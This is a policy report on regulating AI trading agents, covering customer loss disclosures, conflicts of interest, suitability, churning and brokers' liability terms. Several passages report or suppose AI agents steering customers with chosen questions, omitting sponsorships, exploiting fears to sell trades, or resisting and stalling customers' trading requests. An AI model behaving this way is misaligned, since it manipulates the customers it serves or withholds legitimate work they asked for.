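The bluntest of these rules applies to dealers that trade currencies with retail customers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Off-Exchange Foreign Currency Transactions* (2010), a dealer may not open an account until it has given the customer the CFTC's official warning and its own figures on customer losses. The customer must sign a statement that they have received and understood both. The warning in force in July 2026 describes the dealer's role as "a direct conflict of interest" and adds that "when you lose money trading, your dealer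 is making money on such trades". This overstates the gain of a dealer that hedges, but it makes clear that the dealer takes the other side of the customer's trades.

Below the warning, the dealer gives the number of customer accounts and the percentages that were profitable and unprofitable in each of the last four quarters. Customers can ask for five years of these figures. The dealer counts open trades as well as closed ones, deducts all fees and ignores deposits and withdrawals. An account that breaks even counts as unprofitable. According to tastyfx's *FDM public and risk disclosures*, 63.94% of its 7,956 active accounts were unprofitable in the first quarter of 2025, and 71.03% of 8,558 in the second.

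Quarterly figures make a losing product look better than annual ones do. Suppose every customer has a 36% chance of making a profit in any quarter, with results that follow a bell curve and don't depend on earlier quarters. Over a year, the expected loss is four times as large but the typical variation around it only doubles, so about 24% of customers make a profit.

The rule's figures cover only "non-discretionary" accounts. A parallel rule for banks in the Code of Federal Regulations likewise omits accounts over which the bank has investment discretion. If a regulator copied this wording for event contracts, the figures could leave out the accounts that agents trade without approval. The regulator would need to require a separate figure for each agent.

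A more important protection for currency customers is that a dealer may not take the other side of trades in an account that it or an affiliate can trade without the customer's specific authorisation, which must name the exact transaction and amount. A currency dealer therefore can't run an agent that trades a customer's account against the dealer overnight. Event contracts have no rule this strict. Currency dealers must also record any algorithm they use to set customers' prices, including mark-ups, and provide this information on request.

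### Europe's loss percentage

From August 2018, ESMA required each firm that sold CFDs to state in its advertising what percentage of retail accounts "lose money when trading CFDs with this provider". National regulators had found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client. ESMA's temporary order lapsed in 2019, but national regulators replaced it with lasting rules that use much the same wording.

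The percentage covers 12 months, and firms recalculate it every quarter. It factors in costs and excludes accounts that held no CFDs. A firm without a year of data had to quote the range of 74% to 89% instead. Regulators could treat new trading agents the same way.

In Europe, every advertisement shows the percentage of customers who lose money, whereas American currency customers may see their figure only when they open an account. Neither rule requires firms to state how much customers lose. On Polymarket, a percentage alone would not distinguish the many users who lose a few dollars from the few who lose thousands. Firms could add the median result and the average loss of the worst-off tenth.

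### Who can count the losses on Kalshi

Only Kalshi could provide a reliable loss percentage for its platform. Dune, a data company that works with Kalshi, explains that Kalshi's trades, unlike Polymarket's, carry no wallet addresses. Outsiders can estimate what takers lost as a group, but they can't tell whether 1,000 losing trades came from one person or 1,000 people.

Even the group estimates became harder in May 2026. Until then, two free tables from Dune had covered Kalshi's markets and trades. On 13 May, the sports business site Sportico used Dune's data to report that retail customers had lost $117 million on parlays since January. Dune disabled the detailed tables two days later and put the data behind a $40,000 paywall on 20 May, according to the Roosevelt Institute, which was still working on its own analysis. The institute asked for one-off access and got no reply, though Dune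 let it publish results from the data it had already collected. Dune denies any connection with Sportico's article and told the institute it had prepared the change beforehand.

Guzharina (2026) announced in *Kalshi and Polymarket Data, Unified on Dune* that free users would get only daily totals for Kalshi. Polymarket's wallet-level trades were still free on Dune then. By late November, Dune was charging for those too, though anyone can still read them from the blockchain.

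Programmers can still download individual trades from Kalshi, at up to 20 requests a second on its basic tier. If each request returns 1,000 trades, downloading the 400 million that the Roosevelt Institute analysed would take just under six hours, but the institute says that this volume overwhelms programs on an ordinary computer. A well-equipped research group can therefore repeat the analysis, but a local reporter or a curious customer probably can't. Professional traders have more options, since Intercontinental Exchange and Tradeweb have started distributing Kalshi and Polymarket data to institutional clients, according to *75% of Kalshi Users Never Trade* (Chepkova, 2026).

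Independent access matters because Kalshi has disputed other people's figures. Bloomberg's *Kalshi Claims ‘Extortion,’ Then Recants in Feud Over User Losses* (2026) describes a stock analyst who used betting data from a start-up, Juice Reel, to argue that people lose money faster on prediction markets than on gambling apps. Kalshi called the analysis part of an "extortion" plot by Juice Reel, then withdrew the accusation. Juice Reel's founder stood by the data.

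A company can also make losses look smaller by choosing whom to count. According to Straight to the Point's *Numbers Do Lie?*, David Forman of the American Gaming Association suggested that Kalshi counts institutional market makers as users, while outside analysts look only at retail bettors. The association represents casinos and sportsbooks that compete with Kalshi. On a zero-sum venue, including market makers cancels out most of the retail losses. If retail customers lose $100 million and market makers win $85 million of it, users as a whole lose only the $15 million paid in fees.

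Inactive users distort the figures too. Chepkova reports that roughly three quarters of Kalshi's users have never deposited any money. If 74% of those who trade lose money, fewer than 19% of all users do. A disclosure rule would therefore have to require a loss rate that excludes both market makers and people who never traded.

Kalshi could probably produce such figures quickly. Tupikova (2026), in *NYC Council Says Kalshi Users Aged 18 to 20 Lost $8.9m*, reports that New York City Council investigators put the net losses of Kalshi users in that age group at $8.9 million. Losses were far heavier in individual accounts than in institutional ones, according to the Council's press release, quoted by Gouker (2026) in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*. Public trade data does not include ages, so these preliminary findings presumably rely on companies' own records.

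### A notice about the exchange's own trader

The CFTC's proposed rule, *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), would strengthen the disclosures brokers must make about affiliated exchanges and clearing houses. It would also ban an exchange's affiliates from trading on it for their own profit, but allow them to act as genuine market makers under certain conditions.

*CFTC Rule Proposal* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that the CFTC knows of about eight market makers that share ownership with an exchange. Under the proposal, the exchange would have to describe the relationship in language a non-specialist can understand, and could not simply link to another document. It would also have to explain the limits on the market maker, including the rule that the exchange must fill the market maker's orders last at each price. According to Davis Polk (2026), customers would receive this notice before they enter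 orders in each session.

The proposal would improve on fine print, but its definition of an affiliate is weak. Companies count as affiliates if one controls the other or both are under common control. Susquehanna, which makes markets on Rothera, owns 45% of that exchange, according to O'Boyle. If that stake doesn't amount to control, Rothera's customers might never get the notice. As summarised, the proposal also would not make the exchange reveal how much its desk wins from customers.

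The meaning of "session" is also unclear for an agent that never logs off. An agent that stays connected for a month might receive one notice, while one that reconnects every minute would receive 1,440 a day. The customer might see none of these notices. The CFTC took comments until 5 October and asked 77 questions, so the final rule could differ considerably.

### When the software does something else

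A disclosure that misdescribes the software does more harm than no disclosure. Schwab's robo-adviser is the most expensive example. It kept between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash so that an affiliate, Schwab's bank, could lend it out at a higher rate than it paid customers. The SEC found that Schwab's own analysis showed the cash would lower customers' returns for the same amount of risk in most market conditions. Schwab settled for $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and $52 million in repaid profits and interest.

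Schwab had told customers that its bank earned income on the cash in their portfolios, but not that it chose the amount of cash with this income in mind. Suppose a $10,000 portfolio held 15% in cash, and the bank earned two percentage points more on that cash than it paid the customer. Schwab would make $30 a year, or 0.3% of the portfolio, from a service it advertised as having no advisory fee. A trading vendor could similarly disclose its fee per contract without disclosing that it had set the activity slider to maximise fees.

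Investors with BlueCrest, a British hedge fund firm, did not know who was managing their money. The firm moved many of its best traders from its main fund to a private fund for its partners and employees, and replaced some of them with an algorithm that the SEC said made less money with greater volatility. In 2020, BlueCrest agreed to pay investors $170 million without admitting the SEC's findings. A vendor could do something similar by running a strong model for its own trading and a cheaper one for customers.

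The robo-adviser Wealthfront sold investments at a loss to reduce customers' tax bills, and told them it watched for "wash sales", in which an investor buys back much the same investment within 30 days and can't claim the loss immediately. In 2018 the SEC found that Wealthfront had not monitored for wash sales as promised, and that they had occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using this service. Wash sales made up only about 2% of the losses Wealthfront had claimed for customers, which helps to explain why the penalty was just $250,000.

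More recent cases involve companies that exaggerated their AI. In March 2024, the SEC fined the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions a total of $400,000. Delphia said its AI used customers' data to predict which companies would succeed, but it had not built that capability. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In October 2024, Rimar Capital and its owner settled claims that they had raised almost $4 million by promoting an AI trading platform that did not work as advertised.

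The SEC could bring these cases without special AI laws because ordinary fraud rules cover false statements. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive advertising by many vendors that aren't brokers or advisers. But fraud rules mostly punish false statements, and they don't require a vendor to publish its agent's track record if it never advertises one.

### Does disclosure change what people do?

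Some experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

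Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with $17 among those who didn't know, and they earned less for accuracy.

The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt less guilty about exaggerating after giving a warning. Cain and Loewenstein later found, with Sunita Sah, that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the warning came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A customer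 reading a screen alone may therefore feel less pressure than one facing a human broker.

Other researchers have found conditions under which disclosure works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could also penalise the adviser. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found in 2010 that experience and reputation mattered, so the one-off coin experiment may exaggerate the harm. Sah and Loewenstein later showed that advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them when they could. This may be the best argument for disclosure, because a platform that must tell every customer how much its desk wins has a reason to close the desk, even if few customers read the notice.

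Evidence on the CFD warning is less clear. When ESMA renewed its measures, it reported falls in retail accounts, trading volume and customers' money. But it had introduced leverage limits and a ban on bonuses at the same time as the warning, so the warning's contribution is unknown. Firms' later loss percentages don't settle the question either, because they would stay the same if the warning deterred equal proportions of would-be winners and losers. A regulator could measure the warning's effect by having a firm show it to a random half of new applicants and comparing how much each half deposits and loses.

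Research on warnings about other financial products suggests that wording matters. The Dutch financial regulator found that a mandatory slogan in loan advertisements, "Borrowing money costs money", had no measurable effect on behaviour. In an American experiment published in 2011, Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse showed payday borrowers how their fees would add up in dollars over several months. Borrowing fell by about 11% over the next four months. A customer choosing an activity level would learn more from "about $12 a month in fees" than from "trading involves risk".

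### When software reads the warning

An agent can read all of a fee schedule before each order and compare the full cost on several venues, so one of the usual objections to disclosure, that nobody reads it, no longer applies. A platform could attach the total fee and any affiliate's interest to each price it sends, in a machine-readable format.

An agent may still ignore a disclosure it is given. DXRG's agents responded to a prominent sentence about fees but did not become more cautious when told the risk of liquidation. A regulator would therefore have to test whether a disclosure changes an agent's orders as well as its written reasoning.

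The firm with the conflict might also supply the agent. A customer who relies on the vendor's agent to summarise the vendor's disclosures could miss the most important sentence, much as the booking assistants in Wu and colleagues' experiment often left out the sponsorship. The platform should show its own text directly to the customer.

It is not clear whether models exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest, as people did in the coin experiment, but this could happen even if models feel no guilt. If a vendor keeps the sales messages that lead to the most trades, and a warning makes customers more sceptical, the vendor will end up keeping more forceful messages. A regulator could check for this by comparing an agent's messages before and after the vendor adds the warning.

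A customer has not necessarily understood a warning just because their agent has read it. The currency rule requires the customer's own signature, and an agent should not be able to provide it. It makes sense to inform customers when they make a decision themselves, such as adding money, raising a limit or switching off approvals. Monthly statements could then compare the agent's actual results and fees with the original estimate.

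### A disclosure that fits on one screen

The following example covers all five facts. It assumes that 8,000 customers deposited $500 each and used the agent for an average of 100 days.

> **ILLUSTRATION ONLY: the firm and all figures are invented**
>
> **Before you switch on this agent**
>
> **71 out of 100 customers who used it in the past year lost money, after fees.** The median result was a loss of $45 on a $500 deposit. The worst-off tenth lost $310 on average.
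>
> **The agent's record:** Customers deposited $4 million and lost $520,000, including $320,000 in fees.
>
> **Who you trade against:** Mostly other traders, including professional firms. Our sister company, Example Trading, took the other side of 8% of trades. When you lose one of those trades, it gains.
>
> **How we are paid:** You pay 2 cents per contract, win or lose. At the current setting, expect about $12 a month. We keep half and the exchange gets half. The AI developer charges us, not you.
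>
> **What makes it trade:** We set activity to 2 out of 5, or about two 10-contract trades a day. Setting 3 would double that and your fees. The agent looks first at nine contracts chosen by us. Three are on an exchange we partly own.
>
> **[Keep it off]  [Switch it on]  [Switch it on, but never trade with Example Trading]**

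## Suitability: whether an agent should make these trades for this customer

A customer may read an honest disclosure, accept every conflict of interest and still switch on an agent whose trades are wrong for them. Suitability rules make the firm judge whether the trades make sense for the customer, instead of leaving that judgement entirely to them.

FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a rule for American brokers, separates three questions about a recommendation:

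- Is the strategy fit for anyone? The broker must understand its risks and rewards well enough to believe that it would suit at least some investors.
- Is it fit for this customer? The broker considers the customer's age, finances, other investments, tax status, aims, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk.
- Is there too much trading? A series of trades can be excessive even if each one would be acceptable alone.

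In 2020, Regulation Best Interest replaced this rule for recommendations to retail customers, but its duty of care covers the same three questions.

The requirement to understand a strategy is difficult to meet for a firm that offers a language model as a trading agent. A robo-adviser's formula produces the same portfolio whenever customers give the same answers, so its designers can say what it will do. An agent told to find opportunities overnight has no fixed strategy to understand. The firm could test how the agent behaves across thousands of situations and restrict it to the trades it handles acceptably. If the firm did neither, it would find it hard to show a reasonable basis for recommending the agent's trades.

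### Other tests for customers

European firms must assess suitability when they give advice or manage a portfolio. When a customer buys a complex product such as a CFD without advice, the firm applies a weaker appropriateness test, in which it checks only whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. An expert would pass this test even if she could not afford to lose the money.

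American brokers must approve each customer for options trading, even in a self-directed account. In 2021, FINRA found that Robinhood had largely left this job to software it called "option account approval bots". The bots approved some customers under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience trading options. The finding was part of a wider case that cost Robinhood about $70 million.

The National Futures Association (NFA), which oversees American futures brokers, requires a broker to ask for an individual customer's age, occupation, income, net worth and trading experience, and then decide how much warning to give. The NFA says that for some customers, the only adequate warning is that futures are too risky for them, but these customers are still allowed to trade.

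| Test | When it applies | What the firm assesses | If the customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest, duty of care | The broker recommends a security or strategy | The three questions above | The broker may not recommend it |
| EU suitability | Advice or portfolio management | Knowledge, aims, finances and ability to bear losses | The firm may not recommend it or buy it for the customer |
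| EU appropriateness | Complex products without advice | Knowledge and experience | The firm warns the customer, who may go ahead |
| Options approval | Before options trading starts | Whether options are appropriate for the customer | The broker refuses access |
| NFA customer information | The customer opens a futures account | Which risk warnings the customer needs | The firm warns the customer, who may go ahead |

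Robinhood's agents already trade options, so customers who use them for this should have passed the approval test. But the broker applies that test to a person who will presumably choose the trades, and it doesn't clearly require the broker to reassess the customer when they connect an outside agent that trades far more often. Event contracts, which Robinhood sells through its futures subsidiary, fall under the NFA's weaker rule.

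### Why self-directed accounts escape

FINRA applies its suitability rule only to recommendations, and decides what counts as one based on the facts of each case. This limit makes sense because a broker who only executes an order has suggested nothing and may know very little about the customer.

Robinhood relies on the same distinction when it calls its agentic accounts self-directed. If the agent's proposals are recommendations, that label won't protect Robinhood. FINRA doesn't let brokers disclaim its suitability rule, and whether Regulation Best Interest applies doesn't depend on the account's label in a contract.

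Under FINRA's rule, an agent could still explain diversification, compare the past returns of shares and bonds, or assess the customer's finances and tolerance for risk, as long as it did not recommend a particular security.

Tailored messages are more likely to count as recommendations, which trigger suitability duties. A firm that wants to avoid those duties therefore has a reason not to ask whether the customer needs the money for rent.

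### Is a losing strategy suitable for anyone?

Most unsuitable products are too risky for a particular customer, but accepting posted prices on a zero-sum venue loses money on average, which makes it a poor investment for any customer, however wealthy. A high tolerance for risk doesn't change this, because investors normally accept risk in exchange for a higher expected profit, and here the expected profit is negative. On this argument, the strategy is suitable for nobody, so no broker should recommend it.

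FINRA has applied similar reasoning to share trading. In June 2026 it expelled the broker Reid & Rudiger and barred its two founders. According to Orrick (2026), a law firm, they had recommended a market-timing strategy that made it "virtually impossible" for customers to earn a profit. In the worst case, annual trading costs were 111% of the account's value. Share trading is not zero-sum, but costs that high left any customer with almost no chance of profit.

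But if the argument applied to every losing trade, it would also rule out home insurance. Insurers collect more than they pay out, so the average policyholder loses money, yet insurance suits most homeowners. An event contract can similarly insure someone whose income depends on the event. A firm that justifies a trade this way should be able to name the loss that the contract would offset, and the position should be no larger than that loss. The justification does not cover an agent that buys and sells 20 times a day, because that kind of trading does not insure the customer against a loss.

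Entertainment is a legitimate aim too, if the customer sets a budget. Suppose a customer budgets $30 a month for trading for fun. At the Kalshi prices worked out earlier, buying 100 contracts worth 50 cents each loses the customer $2.75 on average, so the budget covers about 11 purchases a month, which an agent could make in one morning.

Even 11 purchases could cost far more than $30, because $30 is only the average loss. If each contract has an even chance of paying, the customer would lose at least $180 in more than one month out of four. The customer can reliably keep to a $30 budget only by giving the agent no more than $30.

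The vendor's best defence would be evidence that its agent wins money from other traders after costs. Such evidence takes a long time to collect. Suppose an agent pays 52.75 cents a contract, including fees, and wins 55% of the time, which is an excellent record. After 100 independent bets, it would still be behind about 31% of the time, and an agent that guessed would be ahead about as often. The skilled agent needs nearly 2,000 bets before its expected profit is twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. These bets must be independent, so twenty contracts on the same football match count as little more than one.

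A vendor would also have to avoid selecting only favorable evidence. If it tries 100 versions of an agent that all break even, about two will pass that threshold by luck, so it must test the version it selects again on new trades. The record should come from real orders, with all costs deducted, and include the results of customers who quit. The vendor should repeat the test as it signs up more customers.

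When a vendor changes an agent's model, it has to rebuild part of the evidence that the agent works. An agent that makes eight independent bets a day takes about eight months to make 2,000. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in British retail finance, counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, so few vendors will keep the same model long enough to prove that it works.

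A negative average return doesn't make every trade unsuitable, but it means the vendor should have to give a reason for trading at all. The vendor has no such reason when an agent seeks profit overnight with no hedge, no entertainment budget and no tested record.

### What an agent could learn about its customer

In *Working on the Front Lines of Investor Protection*, Kelly describes Laura, a single mother who earned less than $40,000 a year. At a broker's suggestion, she opened an account with about $13,500, almost all her savings. In less than a year she lost more than $9,000, while the broker earned more than $11,000 in commissions. Anyone who asked what share of her savings the account held would have known she could not afford such losses.

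Robo-advisers ask such questions in online forms, which the SEC staff's 2017 guidance also covers (reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives*, 2017). The staff had seen robo-advisers choose a portfolio based only on the client's age, income and goals. Some forms gave clients no chance to explain an answer, and some firms had nobody who could follow up.

The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions are clear to clients and draw out enough information to support the advice, and what happens when answers conflict. A form could alert the client to a contradiction or flag it for an employee. If a client rejects the recommended portfolio and picks another, the staff suggested that the firm consider explaining, perhaps in a pop-up box, why a different one may fit the client's aims better. A vendor could do the same when a customer saving for a house deposit moves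 the activity slider to 5.

A conversational agent could assess suitability much better than a form. If a customer says she can tolerate large losses and later mentions that she needs the money for rent, the agent can ask her which is right and what she would have to give up if she lost the whole balance. It can ask again if she mentions losing her job, whereas her answers on a form may not be updated for years.

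Robinhood's agents can also read the customer's other accounts there. A balance of $1,250 matters much less to someone with $200,000 in index funds than to someone with no other savings. The agent can't see credit-card debt at another company, so it would still have to ask the customer about that.

Better information about a customer doesn't guarantee better treatment. In Li's shopping experiment, an assistant steered customers just by choosing which questions to ask. A vendor could also use a customer's fears or hopes to sell more trades. Customers may give whatever answers get them access to the product, as some of Robinhood's options customers apparently did. A vendor should keep a record of the questions as well as the answers, so that an examiner can see whether the agent asked about anything that might have stopped the customer from trading.

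### Churning at software speed

FINRA's enforcement staff look mainly at two measures of excessive trading. Turnover is the value of a year's purchases divided by the average balance. The cost-to-equity ratio is a year's trading costs divided by the same balance, which is the return the customer needs to break even. By custom, a turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio of 20% is a warning sign, though neither proves a violation.

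Suppose an agent has a $5,000 account and makes 20 trades a day of $250 each, on 252 trading days a year. Each trade costs 0.2%, or 50 cents, and half the trades are purchases:

Costs = 20 × $0.50 × 252 = $2,520, or 50% of equity

Turnover = (10 × $250 × 252) ÷ $5,000 = 126

Costs are two and a half times the warning level, and turnover is 21 times. The agent has to earn 50% a year before the customer makes any money, whereas Kelly puts the average return of the S&P, an index of large American companies, at 8% a year over 50 years.

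The calculation assumes that the balance stays at $5,000. If the agent's trades break even before costs and the customer adds no money, the balance falls to $2,480 by the end of the year. The costs then equal about 67% of the average balance. Each trade costs only 50 cents, so no single trade would look alarming.

Turnover can overstate the customer's costs when trades are this cheap. Buying and selling costs 0.4% in the example, so a turnover of 6 would cost the customer only 2.4% a year. Costs would reach 20% at a turnover of 50, or about eight trades a day. On event contracts, turnover can understate costs. If the $5,000 account buys 100 contracts a day at 51 cents when they are worth 50, its costs reach 20% within a year, although its turnover is below 4.

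Cost is therefore the better measure for agents, as long as it includes the spread. Robinhood charges no commission on shares, so a ratio based only on commissions would be zero no matter how often the agent traded.

Until this year, an American broker would probably have stopped the agent in the example within a week if it traded in a margin account, which lets customers borrow. Charles Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* explains that four or more day trades in five business days triggered a $25,000 minimum balance. FINRA (2026) removed both the day-trade count and the minimum from 4 June, eight days after Robinhood opened its platform to agents. Brokers have until October 2027 to make the change.

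The new rule requires customers to keep enough equity for the positions they hold during the day. That limits borrowing but not the cost of frequent trading. Robinhood's finance chief, Shiv Verma, told investors in July that the change had been "a nice tailwind" (Robinhood, 2026). He thought it had probably helped the company more than its rivals because Robinhood's customers have smaller balances.

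### Who controls an account that trades by itself?

According to the lawyer Aaron Hall, to win a churning case under federal securities law, a customer must typically prove that the broker controlled the account, that the trading was excessive for the customer's aims, and that the broker either intended to defraud the customer or recklessly disregarded the customer's interests.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-25* (2012) also limited the test for excessive trading to brokers with control over the account. FINRA's current rule and Regulation Best Interest have no such condition, so a broker can break either one just by recommending too many trades.

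FINRA's first case under Regulation Best Interest was of this kind. Ascensus' *FINRA Issues First Reg BI Enforcement Action* (2022) describes a broker who recommended more than 350 trades between July 2020 and November 2021 to a 63-year-old with a liquid net worth of about $50,000. The trades cost the customer more than $54,000. FINRA fined the broker $5,000 and suspended him for six months. The agent in the example above would make 350 trades in 18 trading days.

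Control still matters in fraud claims, most of all for event contracts, which Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover. A churning claim under commodity law normally requires proof that the firm controlled the level and frequency of trading.

When an agent trades unattended, whoever chose the frequency setting controls how often it trades. If a vendor's default produces 20 trades a day and the customer has never changed it, the vendor is in control in any ordinary sense. The customer's power to switch the agent off doesn't change this, since Laura could have closed her account too. If the customer raises the setting after seeing the likely cost, the customer has taken control. The platform may not control an outside agent's setting or strategy, but it can calculate the cost ratio from its own records.

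Intent is harder to prove because software has none. A firm comes close to reckless disregard if it can see accounts paying half their balance in costs and leaves its default unchanged. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents that devise strategies and execute trades with varying human oversight, and invites brokers' feedback to inform future guidance. That guidance could usefully start with the question of control.

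### Should an agent refuse to trade?

Some models already resist trading. On the July call, Tenev told investors that outside models "aren't familiar with being used for trading" and that "sometimes they'll fight you" over it. He said Robinhood was "hard at work" on the problem, which he treated as a kind of friction, along with the difficulty of connecting two apps.

Some suitability checks surely just get in the customer's way. A customer who has decided to buy $200 of Ford stock doesn't need a lecture on the risks of investing. The agent should place the order after at most one warning about anything the customer may have missed.

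When the customer has left the choice of trades to the agent, however, deciding that nothing is worth buying is part of the agent's job. If Robinhood trains or prompts its agents out of their reluctance to trade, much as DXRG's rewritten instructions reduced its agents' caution about fees, it could remove good judgement along with needless caution.

Robinhood could test whether the caution it is removing is useful by recording every trade that a model declines and calculating what the trade would have earned after costs. If the declined trades would have lost money on average, the caution was worth keeping.

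An agent's decision to refuse a trade is easiest to defend when the customer has asked for it in advance. For example, a customer who set a monthly loss limit of $200 may try to lift it just after losing $200. The agent could decline to lift the limit until the next day. It should never refuse to close a position or return the customer's money, because doing so could trap the customer in a growing loss.

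A model's judgement is not a dependable safeguard, though. DXRG found that models often change their decisions when asked again, so a customer might get a refused trade approved just by repeating the request. Customers can also switch to a more compliant model. The platform should enforce loss and cost limits in its own software, so that customers can't change them by persuading the model, and have the model explain them.

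### Restricting the product instead

Regulators can also restrict what firms sell, which avoids the need to assess each customer. In 2018, ESMA capped leverage on retail CFDs at levels ranging from 30:1 for major currency pairs to 5:1 for individual shares and 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. National regulators later adopted similar caps. DXRG's median futures agent used 5:1 leverage, so a 2:1 cap would have cut its exposure and fees by 60%.

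Such limits suit agents well because they apply no matter who controls the account and don't depend on a questionnaire. But they don't reduce the risk of event contracts, whose buyers usually pay in full. Even without borrowing, someone who buys a 5-cent contract can get back 20 times what they paid or lose all of it.

In July 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority banned the sale of a similar product, binary options, to retail customers. Binary options pay a fixed sum if, for example, a share price is above a certain level at a certain time. The regulator cited their "structural expected negative return" and the conflict of interest between providers and clients. Its reasoning extends the argument that a losing strategy is suitable for no one to a whole product.

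ESMA soon made exceptions. One covered options that lasted at least 90 days and came with an approved prospectus, if the provider hedged its position and earned only a disclosed fee. So ESMA was willing to allow some binary options when the provider did not gain from the customer's loss. Event contracts on an exchange with no affiliated trading desk also avoid this conflict of interest, but their buyers still lose the amount of the fees on average.

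A ban also stops people who have a good reason to trade, and it can push others towards less regulated sellers. After the leverage limits took effect, more European clients asked firms to treat them as professionals, who are exempt from the limits.

A narrower rule would restrict the agent rather than the product. Customers could still buy event contracts themselves or approve an agent's proposals one by one, but an agent could not trade the contracts unattended until its vendor had shown that the agent had an edge. Interactive Brokers already restricts what agents can trade, so such a rule is technically feasible.

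### Britain's Consumer Duty

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes offering fair value, helping customers make informed decisions and avoiding causing foreseeable harm. The duty doesn't guarantee that investments will make money. But a firm could hardly claim that an agent costing half of a customer's balance each year offers fair value, unless it had strong evidence that the agent earns more than that.

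Mills places AI services on a scale by what the person does. At one end, the person operates the AI as a tool. Further along, the person approves actions the AI has prepared, as Robinhood's customers do when approvals are on. At the far end, the person only observes while the AI acts within agreed limits.

Mills finds that the Consumer Duty applies "straightforwardly" when AI supports a human decision, but is harder to apply as the AI becomes more autonomous. Customers may not understand a service that makes thousands of small decisions for them. Their consent at the start may not be enough for continuous trading, and they may lose money before they notice. These concerns apply to the $5,000 account, where the agent makes 5,040 trades a year.

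Mills nonetheless concludes that the framework is sound. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the duty will remain unchanged, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI. The firm also expects a publication on good and poor practice by the end of 2026. Carolan thinks the duty will make supporting customers' agents more complicated for British firms than for American ones.

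The duty binds only regulated firms. Mills warns that general-purpose models can give highly personal recommendations outside the FCA's rules, while regulated firms say the rules stop them from offering similar help. About 26% of British adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realise they would have no formal route to compensation. If the FCA makes regulated agents much more cautious than unregulated ones, some customers will move to the unregulated agents, where they have less protection.

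### The right to make a bad bet

The obvious objection is that adults are allowed to waste their own money. Nobody checks whether a lottery ticket or a sports car is suitable for its buyer. Suitability tests can also be unfair to people with little money, because they tend to give the rich more choice. Under the $25,000 minimum for day traders, someone with $30,000 could trade all day but someone with $5,000 could not. FINRA said that replacing the minimum would give customers "more freedom to participate in the markets", and Verma said the old rule had penalised people with small balances.

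This objection is strong against bans and against agents that refuse a customer's clear order, but much weaker against suitability duties for trades the agent chooses. The customer decided to use the agent but did not choose each contract it buys. If the customer asked for profit, an agent that makes trades with no realistic prospect of profit is ignoring the customer's wishes, so a rule against those trades protects the customer's freedom to decide what the money is for.

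Respect for customers' choices is also a reason to let them bind themselves. A customer should be able to set a loss limit that takes effect at once and that nobody can raise without a delay. This matters especially for people who gamble compulsively, who may choose to make trades they have already tried to rule out.

Most users lose little and a minority lose thousands, so regulators could set default limits that would restrict few people. A default limit of $100 a month, which customers could raise after a day's wait, would hardly ever affect the typical user, but many of the heaviest losers would have to decide after each $100 whether to go on.

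## Waivers, supervision and liability for losses

Brokers' contracts make the customer responsible for nearly everything a trading agent does. Courts and arbitrators will not always enforce those terms, but a customer who wants money back still has to show that a particular firm owed a duty and broke it.

### What customers agree to

Robinhood, Public, Webull and SoFi all leave losses with the customer, as Miczulski notes. For Robinhood, the table quotes the product page on outside agents and the employee test agreement on the in-app agent. Customer terms for the in-app agent may differ. Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* covers the agents that Public hosts. Webull's wording comes from an announcement republished by TMCnet (2026), and SoFi's comes from Composer's *Terms of Service*, which predate SoFi's purchase of Composer.

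| Agent | What the customer accepts | Limit on the firm's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood: outside agent | "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent" | Not responsible for losses from the agent's decisions |
| Robinhood: in-app agent (staff test) | Responsibility for "every trade placed" while approvals are off | No indirect damages, including investment losses |
| Public: hosted agent | Being "solely responsible" for investment decisions and for checking instructions | Twelve months' fees at most |
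| Webull: outside agent | Being "solely responsible for verifying order details before execution" | Software supplied "as is" |
| SoFi: Composer | Being "solely responsible for all investment decisions" | No damages for trading losses |

These terms are fairest when the customer has a real chance to check the agent's work. Public's software shows how it has interpreted an instruction on a confirmation screen, which the customer must approve before the agent starts, so the customer should be able to spot a misreading. After that, Public doesn't warn the customer before each trade. SoFi contrasts Composer's fixed rules with tools that let AI make trading decisions continuously. But Composer's customers can also adopt any of more than 2,000 strategies built by other users "within seconds", and some of these customers will have checked very little.

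Robinhood's product page advertises its in-app agents, but the risk disclosures at the bottom cover only outside agents, which Robinhood says it does not supervise or monitor. It could not plausibly say the same of its in-app agent, because it logged every prompt and action in the employee test. Its defence for that agent is that the model's output isn't Robinhood's own.

Public's cap would limit damages to $120 for a customer who paid $10 a month, and to zero for one who paid nothing. Customers may recover even less under a broader exclusion, in which Public accepts no liability for damages related to "Content", defined to include the tool's interpretations of what the customer typed. Customers also agree to cover Public's losses and legal fees from claims about their use of the service. Read literally, this term could require a customer who sued Public to pay its costs of defending the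 case.

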